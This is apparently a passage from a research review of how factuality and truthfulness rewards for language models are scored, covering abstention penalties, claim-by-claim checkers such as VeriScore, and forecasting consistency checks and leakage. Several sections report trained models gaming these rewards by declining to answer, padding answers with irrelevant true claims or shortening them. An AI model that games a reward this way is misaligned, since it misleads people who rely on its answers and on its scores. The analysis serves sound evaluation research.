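| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
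|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |

They combine the percentages into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, and warn that it can reward guessing. The reason is easier to see once the formula is simplified. If C is the share of questions answered correctly and A the share attempted,

F = 2C / (1 + A)

An extra guess always adds to the number of attempts (A), but adds to the number of correct answers (C) only if it is right. A guess raises the expected F-score (F) whenever its chance of being right is more than F/2. GPT-4o has an F-score of 38.4%, so it would gain by guessing at any answer it thought 20% likely, even though four out of five of those guesses would be false.

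The alternative is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for silence and −p for an error. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds p/(1 + p), which is 50% if p is 1 and 90% if p is 9. This closes the loophole, but somebody has to choose p.

The audits of TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and TRUE, like the comparison of judges by Valjakka and colleagues, tested labels and checkers without optimising a system against them. *Better Call Reward* and *TruthRL* describe systems that were optimised, and both results depend heavily on the score given for declining to answer.

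*Better Call Reward* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of correctness. The model had to end each reply with the line "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". On the 320 test questions, overall accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072 because the share of replies with a usable answer line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. On the roughly 35 questions that the trained model answered, its accuracy was 0.657, compared with 0.556 for the original model on the questions it had answered.

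In whole numbers, the original model gave 160 right answers and 128 wrong ones and left 32 questions without an answer. The trained model gave 23 right and 12 wrong and left 285 unanswered. Four scoring rules turn these counts into very different results:

| Scoring rule | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A missing answer counts as wrong | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Missing answers are left out | 55.6% | 65.7% |
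| Right +1, missing 0, wrong −1 (average) | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Anything except a wrong answer counts as truthful | 60% | 96% |

The trained model scored far worse than the original under the first rule but better under the second. The last rule is roughly TruthfulQA's definition of truthfulness, applied only to the answer line. A grader who read the whole reply would also have to check its legal claims and citations. The trained model scores higher than the original when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times the reward for a right one.

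The researchers are cautious about the apparent improvement. With only 35 answers, the 95% confidence interval around the trained model's 65.7% accuracy runs from 49% to 79%, which includes chance. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy on the answered ones fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, though the trained model answered only five. The mix of questions also changed, with half of the 35 answers coming from two of the sixteen legal tasks. Weighting the original model's accuracy on each task by the trained model's mix gives about 59%, so roughly 3 of the 10 points of improvement are due to which questions were answered.

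It is also unclear whether the model learned to avoid committing itself. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, but the proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit. The average reply grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half. Since the answer line had to come last, many replies probably hit the limit before reaching it. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the limit cut off the answers or the model learned to leave them out, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question.

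In Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, silence was part of the design. (This is not the team behind SimpleQA.) They trained models to answer factual questions with the help of retrieved web pages. One version of the reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave 0 for admitting uncertainty. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, the question set it was trained on:

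| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| Three-level reward, rule-based checker | 0.0% | 3.6% | 96.4% | −3.6 |

The two-level reward produced the most correct answers and the three-level reward by far the fewest wrong ones. The three-level reward scores much higher on the last column, which Wei and colleagues call "truthfulness". But that measure uses the same formula as the three-level reward, so it was bound to favour the model trained on that reward. If the measure penalised an unanswered question more than about 0.7 times as heavily as a wrong answer, the two-level model would score higher.

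In the last row of the table, a simple rule-based program replaced the AI judge that checked answers during training, and the model stopped answering almost entirely. A rigid program tends to reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, which can make answering score worse than abstaining. If 60% of a model's answers are correct and the program recognises 70% of those, an answer earns +1 only 42% of the time and −1 otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16, so saying "I don't know" for 0 is better. The overly strict checker led to overoptimisation, because the model's score from the program presumably kept rising as it answered less, while its score from the AI judge ended lower than it had started.

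Wei and colleagues also graded the finished models with AI judges from three different developers and got similar results, with the three-level model scoring between 35.6 and 39.7. This agreement is evidence that the judges applied the answer key correctly, but not that the key itself is correct. Under the published instructions, a judge must treat the reference answer as always correct, so all three would repeat any mistake in it.

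TruthfulQA scores informativeness separately from truthfulness, so it doesn't have to set a single penalty for declining to answer. "I have no comment" gets only 0.1 for informativeness, or full marks if the question has no answer. The informativeness score shows that some of the truthfulness measured in 2021 came from declining to answer. The best GPT-3 result used instructions to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The model was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 87% for the human participant. When Lin and colleagues varied the instructions, the share of truthful answers changed a good deal, but the share that were both truthful and informative hardly changed.

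A separate score for informativeness works well when each reply makes one main claim. But a generated biography may contain dozens of claims, and nobody can write all of them into an answer key in advance.

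## Long answers checked claim by claim against sources

A short biography can easily contain thirty facts, some of them right and others invented. FActScore, a checking program from 2023, scores each fact separately, and most later checkers follow the same steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims. "Born in Lyon in 1931, she trained as a chemist" becomes three.
2. A search program retrieves documents that bear on each claim.
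3. A language model reads the documents and marks the claim as supported or unsupported.
4. The program reports the supported share, called *factual precision*. The unsupported share is the *hallucination rate*.

FActScore was built for biographies and searches Wikipedia. Two successors from 2024, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and VeriScore, search Google instead. SAFE rewrites claims that are vague out of context and discards irrelevant ones. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) explains that VeriScore's designers thought SAFE's relevance test discarded too many checkable claims, and that VeriScore gives credit for supported claims whether or not they are relevant.

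### Why a shorter answer can score higher

If an answer makes ten claims and eight are true, its precision is 80%. If the system cuts the answer to two of the true claims, precision rises to 100%, but the reader loses the other six true claims along with the two false ones.

SAFE and VeriScore therefore also report recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. They combine precision and recall in an F-score, as SimpleQA does with its two percentages. With K = 10, the long answer scores 0.80 and the short one 0.33. With K = 2, the long answer scores 0.89 and the short one 1.00. So which answer scores higher depends on K, and no fact about the world determines K. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims it extracts for each set of questions.

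Plain precision also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong cause of death. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tries to correct this weakness.

### Training against VeriScore

Chen and colleagues, whose early experiments produced the answer about Leon Wildes and immigration law, used VeriScore as a training reward. They rebuilt VeriScore to check an answer in under five seconds instead of two minutes, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 invented questions that call for factual answers. They warn that a model rewarded only for precision learns to give much shorter answers, because it is easier to get one fact right than fifty.

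Their full reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

T is the number of claims, F is the number supported, and W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The three parts reward precision, detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Setting λ or μ to zero switches off a part, which shows what each one does. These are averages over six sets of questions, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

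| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

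The precision-only model gave more supported facts than before, perhaps partly because of the "+ 1" in the reward. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also favours longer answers. In the example above, the long answer scores 8/11 = 0.73 and the short one 2/3 = 0.67, so shortening the answer no longer raises the reward. The effect fades quickly with length, since 20 true claims out of 20 score 0.95 and 40 out of 40 score 0.98.

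The model did exploit the lack of a relevance test by adding general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Rewarding detail made this worse: the model with the highest precision in the table also had the lowest win rate.

The main reported model uses the precision and relevance parts, with λ set to zero. Its hallucination rate fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and it gave 23% more supported facts. It gave this extra detail without an explicit reward for detail, although the "+ 1" still rewarded it slightly.

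Chen and colleagues also trained a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Its precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's 68.1%, but its win rate was 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for the main model. Precision alone would not have revealed this difference. GPT-4o was judging general quality, so the lower win rate doesn't show that the answers were less true. By VeriScore's count, every trained model in the table made fewer false claims than the original model. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a truthfulness score can rise while answers get worse than it does that truthfulness itself declined.

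*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the loss of detail more clearly. One of its rewards was the average probability, which a separate model estimated, that the claims in an answer were true. On questions drawn from Wikipedia articles, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, while recall, with K = 32, fell from 0.661 to 0.369, or from about 21 supported claims to 12. GPT-4.1, which judged both accuracy and completeness, preferred the trained model's answers only 37% of the time on one test and 15% on another.

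Rewards that ignore factuality tend to favour long, detailed answers, which contain more false claims, as Lin, Gao and colleagues found for ordinary preference rewards in *FLAME* (2024).

When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' result, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. This doesn't refute the original result, because they trained for a tenth as long and adjusted far fewer parameters. They did find the same exploit, with supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that still wrote long answers.

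### An all-or-nothing reward and a reward for each claim

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) proposed a simpler reward. (The two Chens lead different teams.) A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

In the worked example, the ten-claim answer now gets no reward because it contains two errors. The system can get the full reward by removing just those two, but the two-claim answer also gets it. The pressure towards short answers is stronger than before. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, a 30-claim answer has no errors 4% of the time, and a two-claim answer has none 81% of the time.

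The only counterweight is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured in KL divergence. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared strengths for this penalty and found that the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers at 0.001 but stayed informative at 0.003.

With a suitable penalty, all-or-nothing training lowered Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a version trained on a VeriScore reward. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares general answers, the all-or-nothing version's score barely changed (54.7 to 53.9), while the VeriScore version's dropped to 42.2. The all-or-nothing version's biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in errors. Precision alone doesn't show the difference between this cut and the one in the worked example.

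Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped a training run once the model had lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. This is sensible for a developer, but it means the experiment would miss any decline that appears later in training.

In April 2026, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, rewarded claims individually. Their model writes its answer as a list of claims, each with a stated confidence. The reward is

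(number of correct claims) − ε × (number of claims)

with ε = 0.6, so a correct claim earns 0.4 and a wrong one costs 0.6. The ten-claim answer earns 8 − 6 = 2.0, the two-claim answer earns 0.8, and an answer with just the eight true claims earns 3.2. This is the order a reader would want. A claim is worth including if its chance of being right is above ε. At ε = 1, no claim can earn anything, and Liu and Wang found that the model became too cautious.

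A model can also raise a summed score by adding safe claims, however trivial, or by splitting one fact into two. Liu and Wang counter this by giving −1 to any answer that a small AI judge rates as irrelevant, uncheckable or unfaithful to the model's own reasoning. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, deals with repetition by grouping claims that mean the same thing and scoring one from each group.

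After training, Liu and Wang's system drops claims with a stated confidence below 0.8. Its accuracy on biographies was 65.9%, compared with 45.7% for the original Llama model. They also report a 39.9% relative improvement over Chen and colleagues' model, but this figure is unreliable. They took that model's score, 47.1%, from the earlier paper, where the original Llama model scored 25.9% on biographies, not the 45.7% it got in their own scoring. The two VeriScore results for the same starting model thus differ by about 20 points, nearly as much as the gain from training in either paper.

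None of these comparisons locates a turning point, because they report results for finished models instead of following the gold score through training. *RLAC* (2025) comes closer by tracking KL divergence in models that write biographies. With a fixed reward model as the proxy, KL divergence kept growing without a matching gain in factuality.

### What served as the gold standard

In all four experiments with factuality rewards, a machine gave the final verdict on the claims. The machines differed in how closely they resembled the reward:

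| Experiment | What set the reward | What served as gold | What the two shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, FActScore reward | Qwen2.5-72B with a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia | The same model and the same copy | Nearly everything |
| Liu and Wang | VeriScore's verdicts on claims | VeriScore, applied to the model's own list of claims | The checker |
| Chen and colleagues | VeriScore rebuilt with Llama-3.3-70B | The original VeriScore, with its own two models | The method and the search engine |
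| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, looking for contradictions in saved web pages | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, looking for support in documents on the subject | Little by design, though the documents may overlap |

The first row shows that such a gold standard can miss problems in a trained model's answers. Training on FActScore raised Li and colleagues' gold score from 48.7% to 57.6%, but GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only about 30% of the time.

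Chen and colleagues present their switch from the rebuilt VeriScore to the original as partial evidence that the model had not merely learned to satisfy one judge. This is fair, because the original's models might not share a quirk of Llama-3.3-70B, such as accepting claims written in a certain style. But both versions search Google, so switching between them does not correct errors in the search results.

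The simplest error occurs when a claim is true but no web page supports it. Suppose a biography of a little-known chemist makes ten true claims, and the web documents only seven. The biography scores 70%. A model trained on this score learns to leave out the other three claims, which raises its score to 100%. A gold standard that searches the same web will also show a 30-point improvement, even though the original biography was completely accurate.

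The all-or-nothing reward has the opposite flaw. It penalises only contradictions, so an invented detail that no page mentions will pass. The gold standard in that experiment required support, so the same detail would fail. This difference gives the design the best protection of the four against errors that the reward and the gold standard share because pages are missing.

Requiring claims to be supported by a source doesn't help when the source is wrong. If the top search result gives the wrong year for a treaty, the reward and the gold standard will both accept that year and reject the right one. A model can learn the wrong year as readily as it learns a fact. Outdated pages cause the same problem for facts that have since changed. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) identifies time-sensitive claims as a particular problem when a checker searches the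 open web.

Splitting causes some errors too. The same paper describes statements with several parts that the splitter left whole, which the checker then accepted although the evidence covered only one part. Liu and Wang give an example of a claim that lost its context. Asked to continue the series "hydrogen, lithium, boron", a model listed the claim that "the series" starts with the first three elements of the periodic table. A checker that sees this claim without the question can't know which series it refers to. (The claim is also false, since the second element is helium, but the model gave it a confidence of 0.99.)

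Careful splitting may be fairly reliable, however. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 others made no sense without context. These answers did not come from models trained to exploit a splitter, so the error rate could be higher after such training. The result is least reassuring for a system like Liu and Wang's, where the model under test splits its own answers.

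Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of evidence source, the value of K and the AI judge each affected the results more than any of the five training methods they compared. If one of these differs between the reward and the gold standard, an experimenter can therefore mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of training. If none differs, the reward and the gold standard still share errors, and a later section discusses how these affect the apparent turning point.

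### Crowd workers against a search-based checker

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) and compared its verdicts with those of crowd workers on about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the two agreed on 72% of the facts. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than the crowd workers.

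If the sample is representative, SAFE was wrong on 24% of the disagreements, or 6.7% of all the facts, and the crowd workers were wrong on at least 21% of all the facts. An experimenter who used the crowd workers' labels as the gold standard would then have counted many of the workers' errors as SAFE's.

The figures depend on who settled the disagreements and how. According to the DeepMind paper, the researchers relabelled the 100 facts themselves using Google Search, whereas the crowd workers had used Wikipedia. The researchers had built one of the two checkers they were judging, and that checker also used Google Search.

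A true fact might appear in a newspaper but not on Wikipedia. A crowd worker who finds nothing on Wikipedia rightly marks it unsupported. SAFE finds the newspaper and marks the fact supported. The adjudicator also finds the newspaper and counts a win for SAFE. The verdict is right about the fact, but it measures the advantage of having Google, and the worker may have judged her evidence well. If the newspaper is wrong, SAFE and the adjudicator will probably make the same mistake, and the worker's correct label will be counted as an error.

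The researchers also re-examined only disagreements between SAFE and the crowd workers. On the other 72% of the facts, both could have been wrong. If they were both wrong on 5% of those, SAFE's overall error rate would be 10.3% instead of 6.7%. The sample of 100 disagreements is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share SAFE got right is about 67% to 83%.

These problems probably don't reverse the result. The adjudicators would have to be wrong about 26 of SAFE's 76 wins, roughly a third, for the crowd workers to match it. But SAFE's margin could easily be smaller than it looks. Gary Marcus, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI, objected that "superhuman" might mean only better than an underpaid crowd worker. Professional fact-checkers would be a harder test, though they too disagree on ambiguous claims.

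Machines also outperformed human annotators in later comparisons, with similar reservations. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had AI judges pick the more factual of two long answers. Judges with a fact-checking tool matched the reference labels more often than human annotators did. Without the tool, GPT-4o's agreement with the labels ranged from 63% to 78%, depending on its instructions. The paper also cites evidence that people notice fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. This is a serious weakness when human judgements serve as the gold standard, because training can make answers more assertive.

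In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators checked whether sources supported the claims in AI search answers. In a trial on 49 claims, they agreed with each other 87.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash later agreed with one of them on 90.2% of about 100 claims and with the other on 95.0% of a different set. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, which the researchers attributed to a stricter view of what counts as overstatement. When a model agrees with each annotator about as often as the annotators agree with each other, more labels of the same kind can't establish whether the model or the annotator is right.

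There is little reason to prefer a hurried crowd worker to a good AI checker for deciding whether a given page supports a given claim. But the AI checker isn't necessarily the better gold standard for a model trained on search-based rewards. For such a model, a human checker is most useful if they can consult sources that the reward didn't use, such as a printed reference work or an archive. They should judge each claim without seeing the verdict of the reward or the AI checker, and their sample should include claims on which those two verdicts agree.

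Even a human checker depends on existing written sources. The same pages may have been in the model's training data, in the search results used to compute the reward, and in what the checker read. A question about the result of next month's election avoids this problem because nobody can look up the answer until the votes are counted.

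## Forecasting questions settled by events

Forecasting questions appeal to experimenters because the proxy can't contain the answer during training, and the gold label comes later from the event. A wrong answer on a web page therefore can't end up in both the proxy and the label.

These experiments measure how accurate a system's probabilities are, which isn't quite the same as truthfulness, because a 70% forecast isn't false if the event doesn't happen. The usual gold score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

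### Consistency as a proxy for accuracy

Forecasting questions can take months or years to resolve, so Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues looked for a score that is available immediately. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), they asked a forecasting system logically related questions, one at a time, and measured how badly its answers contradicted one another.

One of the ten checks concerns conditional probabilities. Suppose a system gives a politician a 50% chance of winning her party's nomination and a 60% chance of winning the presidency if the party nominates her. The chance that she wins both should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If the system gives 40%, its three forecasts can't all be right.

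To measure the contradiction, the researchers treat the forecasts as market prices and calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. In this example, the trader would move the prices to about 53.5%, 65.2% and 34.8%, which are consistent with each other, and would make about 1.1 cents in a market with a $1 subsidy, whatever happened to the politician. A guaranteed profit of 1 cent or more counts as a failed check. Giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance is roughly enough to fail.

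Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and excluded from the analysis any that did worse than always answering 50%. On questions from two forecasting websites, the forecasters with smaller violations of the conditional check also had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92. On a second set of questions, which the researchers generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. Other checks predicted Brier scores less well. The negation check, which requires the chances of an event and its opposite to add up to 1, had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

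### What happened when forecasts became more consistent

The trader's prices are consistent by construction, so Paleka and colleagues tried using them as improved forecasts. They started with GPT-4o-mini and repeated the adjustment up to four times, which served as a rough measure of optimisation pressure. Besides negation, they adjusted for a paraphrase check (two wordings of a question should get the same answer) and an "expected evidence" check (a forecast should equal the weighted average of the forecasts given that some other event does or doesn't happen). These are the results on the news questions:

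| Adjusted for | Violation of that check, before and after four rounds | Brier score before | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036, 0.004 | 0.185 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013, 0.002 | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036, 0.003 and 0.013, 0.001 | 0.185 | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015, 0.007 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

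The forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks in all four cases, but their accuracy improved in two and worsened in two. In the third row, the Brier score worsened every round while both violations kept shrinking.

The paraphrase result is easy to explain because adjusting for that check averages two answers to the same question (on the log-odds scale), which tends to cancel random errors. Adjusting for the negation check also combines two forecasts, the one for an event and the one implied by the forecast for its opposite. If a model is worse at questions about things not happening, this would carry those errors into its better forecasts.

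Rising violations on the untargeted checks were sometimes a warning sign. After four rounds of adjusting for negation, violations of the conditional check had more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131. But when the researchers adjusted for negation and paraphrase together, accuracy still fell even though the average violation over all ten checks barely changed, from 0.030 to 0.031.

A correlation across unoptimised forecasters doesn't show what will happen under optimisation. Better models tend to know more and contradict themselves less, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation. Removing contradictions from a weak model's forecasts doesn't give it a stronger model's knowledge. Paleka and colleagues warn that a system trained for consistency could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better. The simplest way is to answer 50% to every question, which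 passes all three of the checks they adjusted for.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this lesson than the 0.92 suggests, because the researchers did not adjust forecasts for the conditional check. Repeating that adjustment would have required questions of the form "P, given Q given R", which have no meaning in probability theory. Cost was another obstacle, at about $2,500 per question for four rounds on all ten checks. Negation was already a poor predictor of accuracy on the news questions, so its failure there is not very surprising. The researchers report a very similar pattern on the website questions, which is more informative because negation's correlation with accuracy there was 0.60.

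### Training on outcomes as well as consistency

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) made forecasts both more consistent and more accurate. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to write questions related to each original question. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts for each group of questions, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revised them. The Brier score improved from 0.1517 to between 0.1369 and 0.1385 in three training runs, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82–90%.

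Outcomes did enter the training. The quantity that the smaller model learned to minimise was

0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × distance from the original forecasts + 0.33 × inconsistency

with the Brier score calculated from events that had already happened. If a revision made the forecasts agree with each other but moved them away from what happened, the first term counted against it. Paleka and colleagues' adjustment had no such term. Yuan and colleagues also kept the version of the model that did best on a separate set of later questions, so they could stop before any decline. They tested it on questions published later still, from May to July 2026.

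Their comparisons show how little of the improvement in accuracy depended on rewarding consistency:

| Method | Trained on outcomes | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules that probabilities sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the consistency term | Yes | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | Yes | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 revises the forecasts, with the reasoning | No | −5.8% | −18% |
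| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | No | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent set of forecasts | No | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent, without the reasoning | No | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods both removed every violation, and so got a perfect proxy score, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate.

Yuan and colleagues use an invented election to show why making forecasts consistent doesn't always make them more accurate. A system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right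 and the correction makes it worse. A reader can't tell from the numbers alone which forecast to trust, but might be able to tell from the reasoning behind them, for example if one forecast rests on recent polls and the other on general remarks about the economy.

The two papers don't conflict, because Paleka and colleagues optimised consistency without outcomes or reasoning, while Yuan and colleagues used both. It is hard to tell how much the outcomes contributed, because no comparison removed only the Brier term, and GPT-5.1 achieved more than half of the improvement by rereading the reasoning without further training. The model trained on outcomes without the reasoning improved by only 2.7%.

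### How many events reveal a small decline

A single event says little about a probability. Suppose the true chance of some kind of event is 0.7 and a system's forecasts drift from 0.7 to 0.8 during training. The expected Brier score at each forecast is

at 0.7: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

at 0.8: 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22

so the drift makes the score worse by 0.01. On any one question, however, the higher forecast scores 0.05 better if the event happens and 0.15 worse if it doesn't. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is nine times the effect. Averaging over n questions divides the standard deviation by √n, so for the effect to equal two standard errors,

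n = (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 336

The questions have to be independent, and even then an experimenter with 336 of them has only about an even chance of seeing a difference that large. For an 80% chance she needs about 680. If the drift is half as big, from 0.7 to 0.75, the numbers quadruple. (Right-or-wrong labels need large samples too, for a similar reason.)

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro forecasts better when it can also use GPT-5's research and forecasts on several smaller, related questions. With this extra material, its Brier score on 500 questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The new method scored better in 94.4% of repeated resamples of the questions, which is suggestive but not quite conclusive.

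Real questions are seldom independent, since one election or pandemic can affect hundreds of them. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, each group is equivalent to about 3.6 independent questions, according to the formula for effective votes that Kohli applied to AI judges. The experimenter would then need about 940 questions instead of 336.

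Shared causes also make it risky to select a system by its score on events. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% throughout and scores 0.25. Two overconfident forecasters each assume that a different party will win and answer 90% or 10% accordingly. One of them will score 0.01 and the other 0.81. A developer who selects the lowest score will choose the one that happened to guess the winner, and its expected score at the next such election is 0.41.

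*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and cites a human forecaster who won a 2022 contest by deliberately maximising his chance of coming first. Once a developer has used a set of outcomes to choose a system, those outcomes no longer provide an independent standard for judging it. A fair test then needs new events, preferably from a different period.

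### Answers that leak into old questions

The cleanest test is to collect forecasts now and wait for the events. But a training run may last only days, so researchers usually use *backtesting*, in which they ask about events that have already happened and try to keep the answers from the system. Outcomes are attractive as labels because a system can't have seen them before they happen, and backtesting gives up some of that protection.

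A web search can reveal the answer even when the experimenter restricts it to older pages, because websites update articles without changing the date and an old page may carry a sidebar of current headlines. According to *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), Google's date filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of 393 questions. Forecasts based on pages with serious leaks had a Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for those based on clean pages. That gap is 14 times the decline in the worked example.

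Leaks can also hide overoptimisation. If a system gets better at searching during training, it will find more leaked answers, and its Brier score will improve even if its forecasts of real future events are getting worse.

Better filters help, but *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of search results still contained later facts after filtering. A forecaster may read many results for each question. With 20 results and independent leaks, about 24% of questions would have at least one leak. Yuan and colleagues also used a date filter, from the search company Perplexity, and blocked prediction-market sites. If some answers got through, their model could have learned to trust the reasoning that contained them, and part of the improvement would not carry over to real forecasting.

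A system can sometimes work out the answer to a forecasting question from its wording and the fact that it has already been settled. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If the question has been settled by 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another were easy to answer in this way.

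### Questions that settle early

The same datasets favour events that settle quickly, which distorts the mix of answers. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether various unlikely events will happen before 2036, each with a 5% chance of happening in any given year. After one year, about five of the questions will have an answer, and all of those answers will be yes, because none can be settled as no until 2036. A system optimised on the answered questions would learn to overestimate the probability of unlikely events.

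Short deadlines bias the answers towards no. Bosse and colleagues generated 1,499 questions with deadlines within about three months, and 70.6% of the answers were no. The answer was almost always no when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan in that time. A system could score well on these questions by assuming that nothing will happen soon, but that assumption would work poorly for questions about the next ten years.

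Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could already be known at the time of the test. This would remove the bias in the 2036 example, but it would also rule out most long-range questions, for which a proxy such as consistency would be most useful. The 2024 consistency project includes 900 questions that settle in 2028, and nobody can check until then whether consistency predicts accuracy on them.

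### Who decides what happened

After the deadline, someone has to determine whether the event happened. Bosse and colleagues' human expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so large projects leave most of this work to AI systems.

Paleka and colleagues used a search-based AI system to settle their news questions and estimated its error rate at below 5%. About half of the discrepancies came from contradictory information online, which left the answer unclear even to the researchers. They discarded 2,095 of 4,762 generated questions because the system couldn't settle them or because its answer conflicted with the source article. Discarding these questions probably made the remaining labels more reliable, but it also favoured events with clear online coverage.

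Bosse and colleagues had three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent settle each question, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a fourth judge when their answers differed. An expert rechecked 100 answers and found four errors. Two were wrong verdicts, and two were verdicts on questions that should have had none because the required data didn't exist. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%.

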